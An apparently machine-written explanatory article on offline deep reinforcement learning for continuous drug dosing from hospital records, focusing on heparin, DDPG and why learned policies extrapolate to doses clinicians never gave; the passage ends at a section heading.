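# Offline deep reinforcement learning for continuous drug dosing from patient records, and the risk of going beyond the doses clinicians gave

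## Learning a dosing policy from records of past care

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn a decision rule from a fixed set of past decisions and their outcomes, without trying new actions. Researchers apply it to hospital records to learn rules for dosing heparin, sedatives, intravenous fluids, insulin and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and for setting ventilators. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) reviewed the intensive care studies published between 2010 and 2019. Of the 21 they found, 16 concerned drug dosing.

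The main difficulty is that a patient's record shows only what happened after the dose the clinician gave. The effect of any other dose can only be estimated, and an algorithm that looks for the dose with the highest estimated value tends to choose one whose value has been overestimated.

### One heparin decision

Heparin slows blood clotting. Doctors give it by continuous infusion to keep an existing clot from growing. Too little leaves the patient at risk of further clots, and too much causes bleeding. Nurses monitor its effect using the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot in a laboratory test.

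John Dempsey Hospital's *Intravenous High Intensity Heparin Nomogram* (2016) is a one-page table that converts test results into dose changes. The target clotting time is 60 to 90 seconds. If the result is 54 seconds, the nurse raises the infusion by 2 units per kilogram of body weight per hour and repeats the test six hours later. For a 70 kg patient on the usual starting rate of 18 units/kg/h, the infusion rises from 1,260 to 1,400 units an hour.

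Tables like this work moderately well. *Guidance for the practical management of the heparin anticoagulants* (Smythe, Priziola and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than a quarter of patients in clinical trials still had results outside the target range, and that major bleeding occurs in 3% of patients in recent trials and 4.8% in ordinary practice. Part of the problem is that the response to heparin varies widely between patients and even within one patient, as *Management of Therapeutic-intensity Unfractionated Heparin* (Gouin-Thibault, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) stresses. The table uses only body weight and the latest aPTT, and researchers hope that a rule using more of the patient's record would dose better.

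Applying reinforcement learning to this problem requires writing the nurse's decision as data. The state is what the record holds about the patient at that moment, and the action is the dose. The reward is a number that scores what followed, and the next state is what the record holds six hours later, including a new aPTT. Lin, Stanley and colleagues set up heparin dosing this way in *A Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient Approach to Medication Dosing and Surveillance*. For one group of patients, the reward is close to 1 when the aPTT is within their hospital's target range of 60 to 100 seconds, and close to −1 when it is well outside.

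That reward assumes, on rather weak evidence, that keeping aPTT in range prevents clots. Smythe and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials with adequate starting doses, in which clots recurred in 6.3% of patients whose early aPTT was too low and in 7% of those whose aPTT was in range. A policy could therefore earn nearly the full reward on aPTT without preventing any additional clots.

### The Markov decision process

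The problem can be written as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of each next state s′ after dose a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and dose. Because heparin has a half-life of 60 to 90 minutes, this assumption is plausible for heparin only if the state includes recent doses.

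A policy, written π, is a rule that maps a state to a dose or to a probability distribution over doses. The hospital's table is already a coarse policy. Liu and colleagues likewise compare policies to clinical protocols, and argue that a learned policy can use more of the individual patient's details.

The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

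The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the patient in state s gets dose a now and policy π makes every decision after that. Q-values at successive decisions fit together through the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states. The value of a dose is the reward it brings at the next test plus the discounted value of the patient's resulting state.

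Take the patient at 54 seconds and suppose that only two decisions remain. The reward is 1 if the next aPTT is in range and −1 if it is not, and γ is 0.9. All the probabilities here are invented. At the second decision nothing comes afterwards, so the Q-value is just the expected reward. Say that a patient in range stays there with probability 0.8 if the nurse leaves the rate alone, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A patient who is still low gets another increase of 2 units/kg/h, which works with probability 0.7 and gives 0.4. A patient who has overshot is hard to bring back in one step, and reaches the range with probability 0.2, which gives −0.6. Working backwards to the first decision:

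| Increase now (units/kg/h) | Chance of low / in range / high at next test | Expected reward at next test | Discounted value of what follows | Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 / 0.20 / 0 | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 / 0.70 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

For the middle row, the value of what follows is 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.486. The increase of 4 is the best choice for the next test but the worse choice over two tests, because a quarter of the patients overshoot. It is debatable whether this matters for heparin dosing in practice. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* treats the starting dose as a one-step problem and takes the reward from the aPTT six hours later, which leaves out the discounted value of what follows.

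The equation above scores a policy that someone has already chosen. To find the best policy, one replaces the policy's next dose with whichever dose has the highest Q-value:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q⋆(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all doses a′

The equation appears in this form in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, a study of controlling inflammation in simulated patients. The maximum is over every dose in the action set, including doses that no clinician has given to such a patient.

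The worked example used known probabilities, but a learning algorithm has only a list of recorded transitions, each with a state, a dose, a reward and a next state. It adjusts its Q-values until the two sides of the equation roughly agree across that list.

### What the records contain

A program that learns a game collects its transitions by playing, perhaps millions of times and very badly at first. Learning to dose heparin this way would mean giving patients arbitrary doses and recording which patients bleed. In *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja call the risk of such exploration unacceptable and note that almost all applications in critical care therefore learn from records of past treatment.

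Much of this research uses MIMIC, a public family of de-identified intensive care databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Liu and colleagues report that one version, MIMIC-III, covers 43,000 patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Studies of a single drug have far fewer patients to work with. Lin and colleagues found 2,598 MIMIC patients with both a heparin infusion and aPTT results. More data are available for insulin. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) extracted 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 patients from the newer MIMIC-IV.

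Clinicians keep these records to care for patients, and the records have large gaps. Sabounchi and colleagues list missing values, late entries, inconsistent units and infusion changes without precise times. Lin and colleagues carried the last known value forward where they could, and otherwise used the training patients' average. Both fixes are common, and both put values into the state that nobody measured at that moment. When a patient's aPTT is rising fast, the data can still show a reassuring result from hours earlier.

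Timing is a separate problem because the standard decision process assumes equal time steps. Many studies therefore divide each stay into fixed windows, often of four hours, and summarise what happened in each. If a nurse halves an insulin infusion at one o'clock after a low glucose result and restores it at three, a window covering both changes contains one summary dose and one summary glucose value, and loses the order of events. Frost and Harris call the result a fictional picture of care. They keep the real intervals and discount rewards by elapsed minutes instead of by decision. With their factor of 0.999 per minute, a reward one hour away counts for 0.94 of its value and a reward six hours away for 0.70. They also tried a fixed factor of 0.95 per decision, which would discount both rewards equally if each came at the next decision.

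Decisions to leave the dose unchanged are also hard to find, because the chart shows changes of rate but usually has no entry for a nurse who looked at the result and left the pump alone. To identify these decisions, Frost and Harris treat every blood glucose measurement as a decision. They look at the infusion from 5 minutes before the measurement to as much as 30 minutes after it, and label the decision "maintain" if the rate changed by less than 0.25 units an hour. This convention seems sensible, but a different one would give a different dataset.

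### The behaviour policy

The behaviour policy, written β, describes the doses clinicians gave in each state. In the records, β(a | s) is the probability that a patient in state s received dose a. The policy combines the hospital's protocol with the judgement of everyone who departed from that protocol over the years the database covers, so no single person follows it.

Those departures matter because a hospital that always followed its table would generate records with almost nothing to learn from. At John Dempsey, the table prescribes an extra injection of 5,000 units and an increase of 4 units/kg/h for an aPTT of 47 seconds. If every such patient got exactly that, no analysis of the records could show whether a smaller increase would have done better. Lin and colleagues say their algorithm can learn from historical data as long as the doses vary enough.

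Combining records from different hospitals is one way to get variation in doses. For the same result of 47 seconds, Downstate Health Sciences University's *Adult Heparin Protocols* (2026) calls for increasing the infusion by 2 units/kg/h, with no injection. But 47 seconds may not mean the same thing at both hospitals, since laboratories use over 300 combinations of reagent and instrument for this test, by Smythe and colleagues' count.

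Variation within one hospital is also hard to interpret because, as Lin and colleagues note, the records often do not directly give the reason for a departure from protocol. A doctor who ordered less heparin than the dosing table specifies may have noticed blood in a drain, in which case the outcome reflects the bleeding as well as the dose.

### Why use continuous doses

An infusion pump can run at any rate within its range, but many studies divide that range into dose bins and treat each bin as one action. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, a paper on sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection), includes a table with four bins for intravenous fluid: 1–50, 50–180, 180–530 and above 530 ml an hour. Patients given 190 and 520 ml an hour count as having received the same treatment, although the second got nearly three times as much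 fluid. If the policy recommends the top bin, the nurse has no specific rate to enter, because the bin has no upper limit.

Narrower bins would fix this for one drug, but the number of combinations grows quickly with several. Five dose levels each for two drugs make 25 actions, five levels for four drugs make 625, and ten levels for four drugs make 10,000. The algorithm must estimate a value for every combination in every kind of patient, and most combinations will have few or no cases. Most earlier work on sedation in intensive care kept to 27 options or fewer, according to *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026). That study instead uses four continuous doses and data from 47,144 stays. *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise uses continuous doses, one of the sedative propofol and one of the opioid fentanyl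 for each hour of treatment. That study and Lin and colleagues both use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that outputs a dose on a continuous scale.

Sorting doses into bins loses almost no detail when staff adjust a single drug in round steps and the bins match those steps. Frost and Harris found that clinicians change insulin infusions this way. Fourteen classes of dose change, from 0.5 to 5 units an hour up or down, reproduced the recorded changes with a mean error of 0.017 units an hour. Heparin may be similar, because Downstate's protocol rounds infusion rates to the nearest 50 units an hour. A better reason to use continuous doses is that the grid of possible dose combinations becomes large when several drugs run at once.

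A continuous scale, though, lets the policy choose doses between and beyond the recorded ones, and for many of these the records include no comparable patient who received them. The scale adds no information about rarely used doses.

### Support and overlap

A safety check that compares a recommended heparin rate with the range of all heparin rates in the hospital can accept a dose far too high for the patient's weight. Downstate's protocol starts patients with a clot in a deep vein or in the lungs at 18 units/kg/h, which before rounding is 1,980 units an hour for a 110 kg patient and 810 for a 45 kg patient. If a policy recommended 1,980 units an hour for the 45 kg patient, the dose would be 44 units/kg/h, nearly two and a half times the usual starting rate. We would not expect the records to contain any such case, but the check would accept the recommendation because 1,980 is an ordinary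 rate for heavier patients.

The support for a patient's state is the set of doses that clinicians gave to similar patients often enough for the records to show what happens afterward. A dose outside that set is out of distribution, even if it is common in other patients. Here, 1,980 units an hour is within the support for the heavier patient but out of distribution for the lighter one.

Expressing doses per kilogram would catch this case, but weight is only one part of the state. Under the John Dempsey table, the nurse raises the infusion rate by 4 units/kg/h below 50 seconds, but at 110 seconds stops the infusion for half an hour and restarts it at a lower rate.

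It can also be hard to judge whether the records support a dose. A rate of 810 units an hour in the 110 kg patient is about 7 units/kg/h, far below the protocol's starting rate. But Smythe and colleagues report that obese patients have reached the target range on anything from 5 to 12.8 units/kg/h, so whether this rate is supported may depend on the patient's height. Because the dose is continuous and Frost and Harris's data has 140 possible features, hardly any two cases match exactly, and someone has to decide how similar the cases must be and how many are enough.

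Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, has the same requirement, called overlap or positivity. We can compare two treatments in a given kind of patient only if such patients had some chance of receiving each one. For a dosing policy, this means that β(a | s) must be above zero wherever π(a | s) is. Each dose the policy picks must be one that clinicians sometimes picked for such a patient, though the policy need not resemble usual practice on average. Sabounchi and colleagues point out that entrenched treatment habits limit overlap in intensive care data.

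Overlap also shrinks over a course of treatment. If clinicians agree with the policy half the time at each six-hourly test, only about one patient in 256 will have received the doses it recommends through eight tests, or two days. Even where there is overlap, the comparison may be unfair, because two doses may both be common in a group of patients while the sicker patients receive one of them more often.

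If no similar patients in the records received a given dose, its estimated Q-value is an extrapolation. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that value-based learning on a fixed dataset may greatly overestimate the value of such treatments.

The same limits apply to evaluating a finished policy. Off-policy evaluation uses old records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) reweights past patients according to how likely the new policy was to treat them as their clinicians did. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) trains a separate network to predict the new policy's return. If no 45 kg patient in the records received 1,980 units of heparin an hour, WIS has no examples of that treatment to reweight, and FQE has to extrapolate from other cases.

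## Why an actor-critic trained on fixed data picks doses nobody gave

Poor estimates for unsupported doses do harm mainly when a policy chooses those doses, and DDPG tends to choose them because each round of training moves its policy towards whichever dose has the highest estimate. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm and used it to solve more than 20 simulated physics tasks, such as balancing a pole and walking. In all of those tasks the program could try an action and observe the result, which is impossible when Lin and colleagues apply the same algorithm to hospital records.

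### DDPG step by step

DDPG trains two neural networks. The critic takes in a state and a dose and outputs an estimated Q-value, Q(s, a). The actor takes in a state and outputs one dose, π(s). The actor saves computation. With five dose bins, a program can find the best one by comparing five Q-values. On a continuous scale, it would have to search for the best dose at every decision. Lillicrap and colleagues judged this kind of search too slow, so they trained a network to output the action directly.

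Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the replay buffer, a store of past experience.
2. Compute a target for each transition: y = r + γ Q′(s′, π′(s′)).
3. Adjust the critic to shrink its loss, the average of (y − Q(s, a))² over the batch.
4. Adjust the actor so that its doses have higher Q-values.
5. Move the target networks, Q′ and π′, a small way towards Q and π.

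In the original algorithm, the buffer keeps changing. The actor picks an action, the program adds random noise to it and carries out the noisy action, and the result goes into the buffer, which drops its oldest entries when it is full. The program draws each training batch from the buffer at random so that the batch doesn't consist of successive, nearly identical moments. With hospital data, the buffer is the table of records, and nothing new enters it.

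The target networks are slow copies of the critic and the actor. If the critic computed its own targets, every update to it would also shift the targets, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that such training tends to diverge. After each batch, each copy's parameters θ′ therefore move only slightly toward the original's parameters θ, becoming τθ + (1 − τ)θ′ with τ much smaller than 1. At τ = 0.005, a copy needs about 140 updates to close half the gap to an unchanging network. This steadies the training but adds no information about untried doses.

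The actor's adjustment uses the chain rule. Its parameters θ move in the direction

average over the batch of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇_θ π(s), with a = π(s)

Here ∇ₐQ is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the dose, and ∇_θ π describes how the dose changes with the actor's parameters. Where the slope is positive, the actor raises its dose. The formula uses only the states from the records, not the doses that clinicians gave.

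Unsupported doses enter the critic's training through the target. In step 2, s, a, r and s′ all come from a patient's chart, but π′(s′) is the dose the actor would give next. The chart usually also contains the clinician's next dose, but DDPG ignores it because the Q-value is supposed to describe what happens under the new policy. If no similar patient received the actor's dose, the critic is training on a value it extrapolated.

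### A worked example with three doses

Suppose clinicians gave patients in a given clinical state 8, 11 or 14 units of a drug, and the hospital's upper limit is 20. The true value of a dose a is 1 − ((a − 14)/6)², so the best dose is 14 units, with a value of 1. The critic is trained only on the values at the three recorded doses. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fit the critic as a straight line by least squares, which gives a slope of 0.167 per unit.

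| Dose (units) | Did clinicians give it? | True value | Critic's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | yes | 0 | 0.08 |
| 11 | yes | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 14 | yes | 1 | 1.08 |
| 17 | no | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 20 | no | 0 | 2.08 |

The critic's error is at most 0.17 on the recorded doses, so a check against the records would show nothing alarming. But its estimate always rises with the dose, so the actor keeps raising the dose until it reaches the limit of 20. The critic's estimate there is 2.08, while the true value is 0.

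Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this kind of mistake extrapolation error. It arises when the policy selects a dose that is absent or rare in the data for that state.

A straight line is a crude critic. A parabola through the three points would recover the true curve exactly, and the actor would settle at 14, but only because the true curve happens to be a parabola. Adding 0.003(a − 8)(a − 11)(a − 14) to the true curve gives another curve that passes through all three points. It stays within about 0.03 of the true curve between 8 and 14 units, but reaches 1.94 at 20. No analysis of the three recorded values could distinguish the two curves.

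Most real critics also tend toward a straight line far from their training data, because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured the effect on four standard datasets from simulated control tasks. The recorded actions averaged 0.62 to 0.84 of the maximum possible size, while the actions with the highest estimated value averaged 0.95 to 0.99, almost at the edge of the allowed range. These critics were trained on targets that used the recorded next action, so step 2 of DDPG did not contribute to this result.

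### How maximisation and bootstrapping enlarge the error

Extrapolation can also produce estimates that are too low, but choosing the highest estimate favours the ones that are too high. For example, two doses might each have a true value of 0.5, with each estimate independently and equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Both estimates are right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. With ten such doses, the highest estimate is almost always 0.6.

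In hospital records, the critic's errors are usually largest for doses that few patients received, so its highest estimate is often for a dose clinicians rarely gave. Underestimating a dose does less harm because the policy avoids that dose, although it may then miss a good treatment.

Bootstrapping, the use of the critic's own estimates in its targets, carries the error back to earlier decisions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the process: "maximization selects the optimistic error, and bootstrapping then propagates it". In the example, with γ = 0.9, the target for a dose given one step before the patient reaches this state includes 0.9 × 2.08, or about 1.9, for what follows. The correct amount would be 0.9 if the best possible dose came next, and 0 for the dose the actor picks. The estimate for the earlier dose is therefore badly wrong too, even if thousands of patients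 received that dose.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that the total error at a state and dose is at most the fresh error from the latest fit plus the discount factor γ times the largest error at the next state. When γ is near 1, errors can accumulate over many decisions. At γ = 0.99, a fresh error of 0.1 at every decision could add up to 10.

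Sometimes the critic's estimates do not settle at all. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, trace this to a feedback loop they call self-excitation. Suppose a critic has a single weight w and values every dose a at w × a. One record has a dose of 14 units, the actor picks 20 units at the next decision, and the target is above the estimate. Training then raises w, say by 0.01. The estimate for 14 units rises by 0.14, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the target rises by 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. The gap has widened, so the next update raises w again, and the cycle repeats. If the actor had picked 14 units at the next decision, the target would have risen by only 0.126 and the gap would have narrowed.

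Yue and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for neural networks. In their experiments, it predicted which training runs would diverge, and in the runs that diverged, the policy's actions drifted to the border of the allowed range. Their theory leaves out the slowly updated target networks that DDPG uses, so its predictions of when a run will collapse do not carry over directly to DDPG.

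### Why trying the dose fixes the error

An online learner would give 20 units, observe a value of 0, and add that result to its buffer. In the example, refitting the line to four points instead of three lowers the estimate at 20 units from 2.08 to 0.36 and makes the slope slightly negative, so the actor moves away from 20. A straight line cannot represent a peak at 14, but a more flexible critic would find it after a few more trials.

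Overestimation can be useful in online learning. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that it leads the learner to try actions it has little data on, and the results then correct the estimates. Lillicrap and colleagues compared DDPG's estimates with the returns it obtained and found the estimates accurate in simple tasks and worse in harder ones, although the policies for the harder tasks were often still good.

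In offline training, the actor can recommend 20 units in every round, but the data will never include an outcome for that dose. Further training only fits the same three points again.

### The simulated-robot experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with simulated robots, chiefly Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. In a simulator, they could run the finished policy and see how well it did, which hospital records do not allow. They trained DDPG offline on three datasets and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

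The "final buffer" dataset was meant to cover a wide range of states and actions. It contained everything a DDPG agent experienced while learning online for a million time steps with a lot of random noise in its actions. A new agent then trained on this dataset.

In the "concurrent" experiment, two DDPG agents trained at the same time from one shared buffer, but only one acted in the simulator. The other used the same algorithm and data but started from different random weights.

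To build the "imitation" dataset, the researchers trained 15 DDPG agents, picked the best five as experts, and had each generate a million transitions for new agents to learn from.

In all three settings, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data. The paper shows the gaps in graphs and gives no table of scores, but the gap was large in every trial of the concurrent experiment. This result is the most surprising, because the shared data were good enough for the other agent to learn from. Unlike that agent, the offline agent could not try its own choices and correct its mistakes from the results.

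The offline critics' value estimates were also unstable or diverged on all three datasets, while those of the agent acting in the simulator stayed stable. The researchers compared the estimates with true values, which they measured by starting from 100 recorded states and actions, running the current policy to the end of the episode, and adding up the discounted rewards.

The imitation dataset, which consists of good actions with little variation, is probably the closest to a hospital where most staff follow a good protocol. The offline agent soon began to take actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged quickly, and it failed to learn the task. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, did better on this dataset than any of the reinforcement learning methods in the paper.

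The same paper gives a small example in which a much simpler method fails on perfect data. There are two states and two actions. In state 0, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, action 0 earns nothing and leads back to state 0. The data contain only these two transitions, which are optimal. The method estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded cases of that action in similar states. It has only one case of each action, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, action 1 gets 5.26 and action 0 gets 4.74, so the method picks action 1 in both states, even though it earns nothing in state 1. A clinical equivalent would be to conclude that a large heparin increase suits everyone because the patients who received it needed it and did well.

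Offline DDPG succeeded in two easier tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm, after training on only 5,000 time steps of random actions. In problems this small, random actions cover most of what can happen, so the critic needs to extrapolate very little.

### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to three related causes, and more data would not help equally with each.

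The worked example is a case of absent data. No similar patient received the dose, so the network has to extrapolate from the nearest cases, and its estimate may be arbitrarily bad. More records from the same hospital help only if they include a similar patient who received the dose.

Model bias arises when the data contain too few cases of a dose to show how often each outcome follows it. Suppose a dose causes bleeding in one patient in ten, and the records include three similar patients who received it. The probability that none of them bled is 73%. If none did, the critic would learn that the dose never causes bleeding, even though the dose is in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a single transition is enough when every action has a fixed result, but patients do not respond that predictably. More patients on the same dose reduce this bias.

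Training mismatch can remain even when the right cases are present. The critic's loss counts every recorded transition equally, so common doses dominate it, whatever doses the new policy prefers. In the straight-line example, if 100 patients had received each of 8, 11 and 14 units, and three had received 20 units, with a true value of 0, the fitted line would still give 1.82 at 20 units. A neural network could also fit those three patients, but they make up only 1% of its training data. Giving them more weight would help, but if nobody had received 20 units, there would be no cases to weight.

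### What later work confirmed and qualified

The 2018 robot experiments focused on one algorithm. Kumar and colleagues soon found the same failure with another, soft actor-critic, in a simulated running robot. When trained on expert data, the policy had negative real returns, while its estimated Q-values were very large and positive. Adding more samples of the same expert behaviour did not fix the problem.

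In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. The passive agent generally failed to learn properly from the same data as its active twin. Atari games have a small set of discrete actions, so sorting doses into bins would not remove the problem.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure but does not cause it, and they attribute it mostly to networks extrapolating wrongly from narrow data. When they gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, its overestimation relative to the active agent disappeared, but in all but the easiest games it still did not learn to play well. In another test, they stopped training an agent partway, copied it, and let the copy continue learning from the original's games. The copy's play collapsed, even when they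 trained it to predict the observed returns without bootstrapping. The three-dose example is consistent with their conclusion because the estimate of 2.08 exists before any bootstrapping. A one-step problem, such as choosing only the starting dose of heparin, avoids propagating errors through bootstrapping, but the network still has to extrapolate.

When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. Getting such data for a dosing policy would mean treating patients with the doses it recommends.

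Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) reported more favourable results in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They logged 50 million transitions for each of 60 Atari games while an agent learned to play, then trained other agents offline on the logs. The original algorithm, DQN, beat the fully trained online agent in only 17 games. Changing how the network's weights were updated raised this to 41, and a new method that randomly mixes several value estimates reached 49. None of these agents had a rule keeping it close to the recorded actions.

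Agarwal and colleagues also recreated the final-buffer experiment with simulated robots. Offline DDPG again did poorly, but TD3, a successor that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data. TD3 did about as well as BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, which chooses only among actions that resemble recorded ones. The final-buffer result was therefore largely due to a weakness of DDPG, and a better algorithm could learn from varied data. Dosing policies that use plain DDPG still have this weakness.

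Hospital records are probably not varied enough for the optimistic result to carry over. The game logs included everything from a beginner's random moves to skilled play. In a test on five games, agents trained on 10% of the data roughly matched the online agent on most of them, but performance fell drastically with 1%, or 500,000 transitions. The insulin dataset of Frost and Harris, which is large by clinical standards, has about 376,000 decisions, though the comparison is loose because a patient's chart and a game screen are very different inputs. The agents' play also got worse after too much training, and the researchers chose when to stop by having them play the game. Choosing when to stop training a dosing policy that way would require testing it on patients.

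Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) found in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* that standard algorithms matched or beat those designed for offline learning when the training data came from deliberate exploration without regard to reward. Clinicians do not explore this way, so work on medical data has to rely mostly on changing the algorithm.

*SMAC* (2026) identifies error in the value estimates as still the main problem that offline methods try to solve, and groups most of the remedies by where they intervene. Some keep the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, as TD3+BC does by penalizing departures from them. Some keep the policy from supplying unrecorded actions to the critic's target. Others lower the estimated value of actions outside the data, as conservative Q-learning (CQL) does.

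Such remedies can fail when data are scarce. Yue and colleagues trained several of these algorithms on a random 1% of the transitions in standard robot datasets, and the value estimates diverged for all of them, including those that constrain the policy and those that lower the estimates. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, to the critic stopped the divergence. Across nine tasks, it raised the total score of CQL from 50 to 300 and that of TD3+BC from 70 to 228. It made little difference with the full datasets.

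But layer normalisation does not keep the policy away from extreme actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* repeated its measurements with layer normalisation in the critic, and the actions with the highest estimates still averaged 0.94 to 0.99 of the maximum size. In a dosing system, such a critic's estimates could be stable and still be highest at the maximum permitted dose.

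## Heparin: a plain DDPG policy learned from two hospitals

Lin and colleagues trained their heparin policy with plain DDPG, without any of these remedies. It is an early example of a continuous dosing policy learned from hospital records, and researchers still use their evaluation method.

Heparin is a natural drug to try this on because the range between too little and too much is narrow, and a blood test shows the effect of each dose within hours. If the reward were based on survival, it might come only once, days later. Heparin dosing also seems to have room for improvement, as *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a hospital where up to two-thirds of patients got a suboptimal first dose.

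### The 2016 forerunner

Nemati, Ghassemi and Clifford had already tried reinforcement learning on heparin dosing in 2016, in *Optimal Medication Dosing from Suboptimal Clinical Examples*. They took up to 48 hours of data from each of 4,470 MIMIC patients and sorted the doses into six bins. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from a series of measurements, summarised each patient's state, and a neural network estimated the value of each bin.

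To judge the policy, Nemati and colleagues grouped the doses clinicians gave by how far they were from the policy's recommendation. The group closest to the recommendations had the highest accumulated reward throughout the 48 hours, and the researchers concluded that their approach performs better on average than clinical practice.

The paper illustrates the policy with one patient, whom the clinician first overdosed, then took off heparin, and finally underdosed. The policy's recommendation starts slightly above the average dose for all patients and then settles at that average. A rule that gave every patient the average dose would have looked almost the same here, though one patient can't show how the policy doses everyone.

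### Two hospitals and two rewards

Lin and colleagues used the records of 2,310 intensive care patients from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in addition to the 2,598 MIMIC patients. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Based Decision Support System for Heparin Dosing*, Lin (2017) reports 30 inputs for MIMIC and 49 for Emory. They include vital signs, blood gases, platelet count and measures of kidney and liver function, along with the heparin doses and clotting results of the previous three hours.

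For MIMIC, the reward is the same one Nemati and colleagues used:

r = 2/(1 + e^(−(aPTT − 60))) − 2/(1 + e^(−(aPTT − 100))) − 1

At an aPTT of 50 seconds, both fractions are close to 0 and the reward is −1.00. At 80 seconds, the first fraction is close to 2 and the second is close to 0, so the reward is 1.00. At 120 seconds, both are close to 2 and the reward is −1.00 again. The curve is nearly a step, rising from −0.76 at 58 seconds to 0.76 at 62 seconds. It is flat outside the range, so an aPTT of 200 seconds gets about the same reward as one of 110, although the patient at 200 is in more danger.

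The limits of 60 and 100 seconds also don't hold for every laboratory. Gouin-Thibault and colleagues note that an American expert group recommended against any fixed range in seconds, because reagents and instruments differ. *In-house chromogenic anti-factor Xa assay* gives a range of 79 to 127 seconds for one laboratory. A patient there with an aPTT of 65 seconds would be below the range, but the reward under this formula would be 0.99.

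Instead of aPTT, Emory uses the heparin level, which measures the drug's activity in the blood. Its protocol has two targets: 0.3 to 0.5 for patients at high risk of bleeding and certain others (the "low standard"), and 0.5 to 0.7 for patients at high risk of clots (the "high standard"). The reward has a similar shape for each target but gentler slopes, and it peaks at only 0.42.

The Emory records do not show which standard the clinician chose. Lin inferred it by comparing each patient's actual doses with what the two protocols would have prescribed, and used it to compute the reward. But the standard is not one of the policy's inputs, so two patients with identical inputs can have different targets, and the policy has to give both the same dose.

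### Training on logged doses

The thesis follows the usual DDPG steps but uses the clinicians' recorded doses instead of the agent's own. Only the fixed range of the actor's output limits how far its doses can move from the clinicians'. The paper calls this a "clinician-in-the-loop framework", but the clinicians in the records never saw a recommendation.

Lin and colleagues rely on variation in the clinicians' doses to find a better policy. The doses must vary among similar patients and include those the policy will choose. Some of the variation at Emory comes from the two standards, which start at 15 and 18 units/kg/h, and clinicians chose between them according to the patient's risks. Offline DDPG did badly even on Fujimoto and colleagues' final-buffer data, which were deliberately varied.

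The critic is harder to train because the policy recommends a dose every hour, while Lin and colleagues give four hours as a typical interval between aPTT tests. The thesis describes filling the gaps with the last result and taking the reward from the next hour's value. With a test every four hours, the reward for three in four doses would then come from blood drawn before the dose could act. The critic can connect those doses with later results only through bootstrapping, and the discount factor of 0.99 per hour lets errors accumulate over many steps.

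Lin also trained an ordinary classifier to predict which of four ranges the next Emory heparin level would fall into, given the patient's state and dose an hour earlier. The classifier, which had much the same information as the critic, was right for 43% of the test cases.

DDPG did far better on simulated patients in the same thesis. It could try doses on a mathematical model of blood clotting, with a test every hour, and after about 130 simulated patients it scored roughly 23 of a possible 24 points per day. A version of Q-learning with nine fixed doses still scored below −10. This is good evidence that DDPG can learn to dose heparin when it gets feedback on its own doses, which neither hospital's data could provide.

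### Scoring the policy by distance

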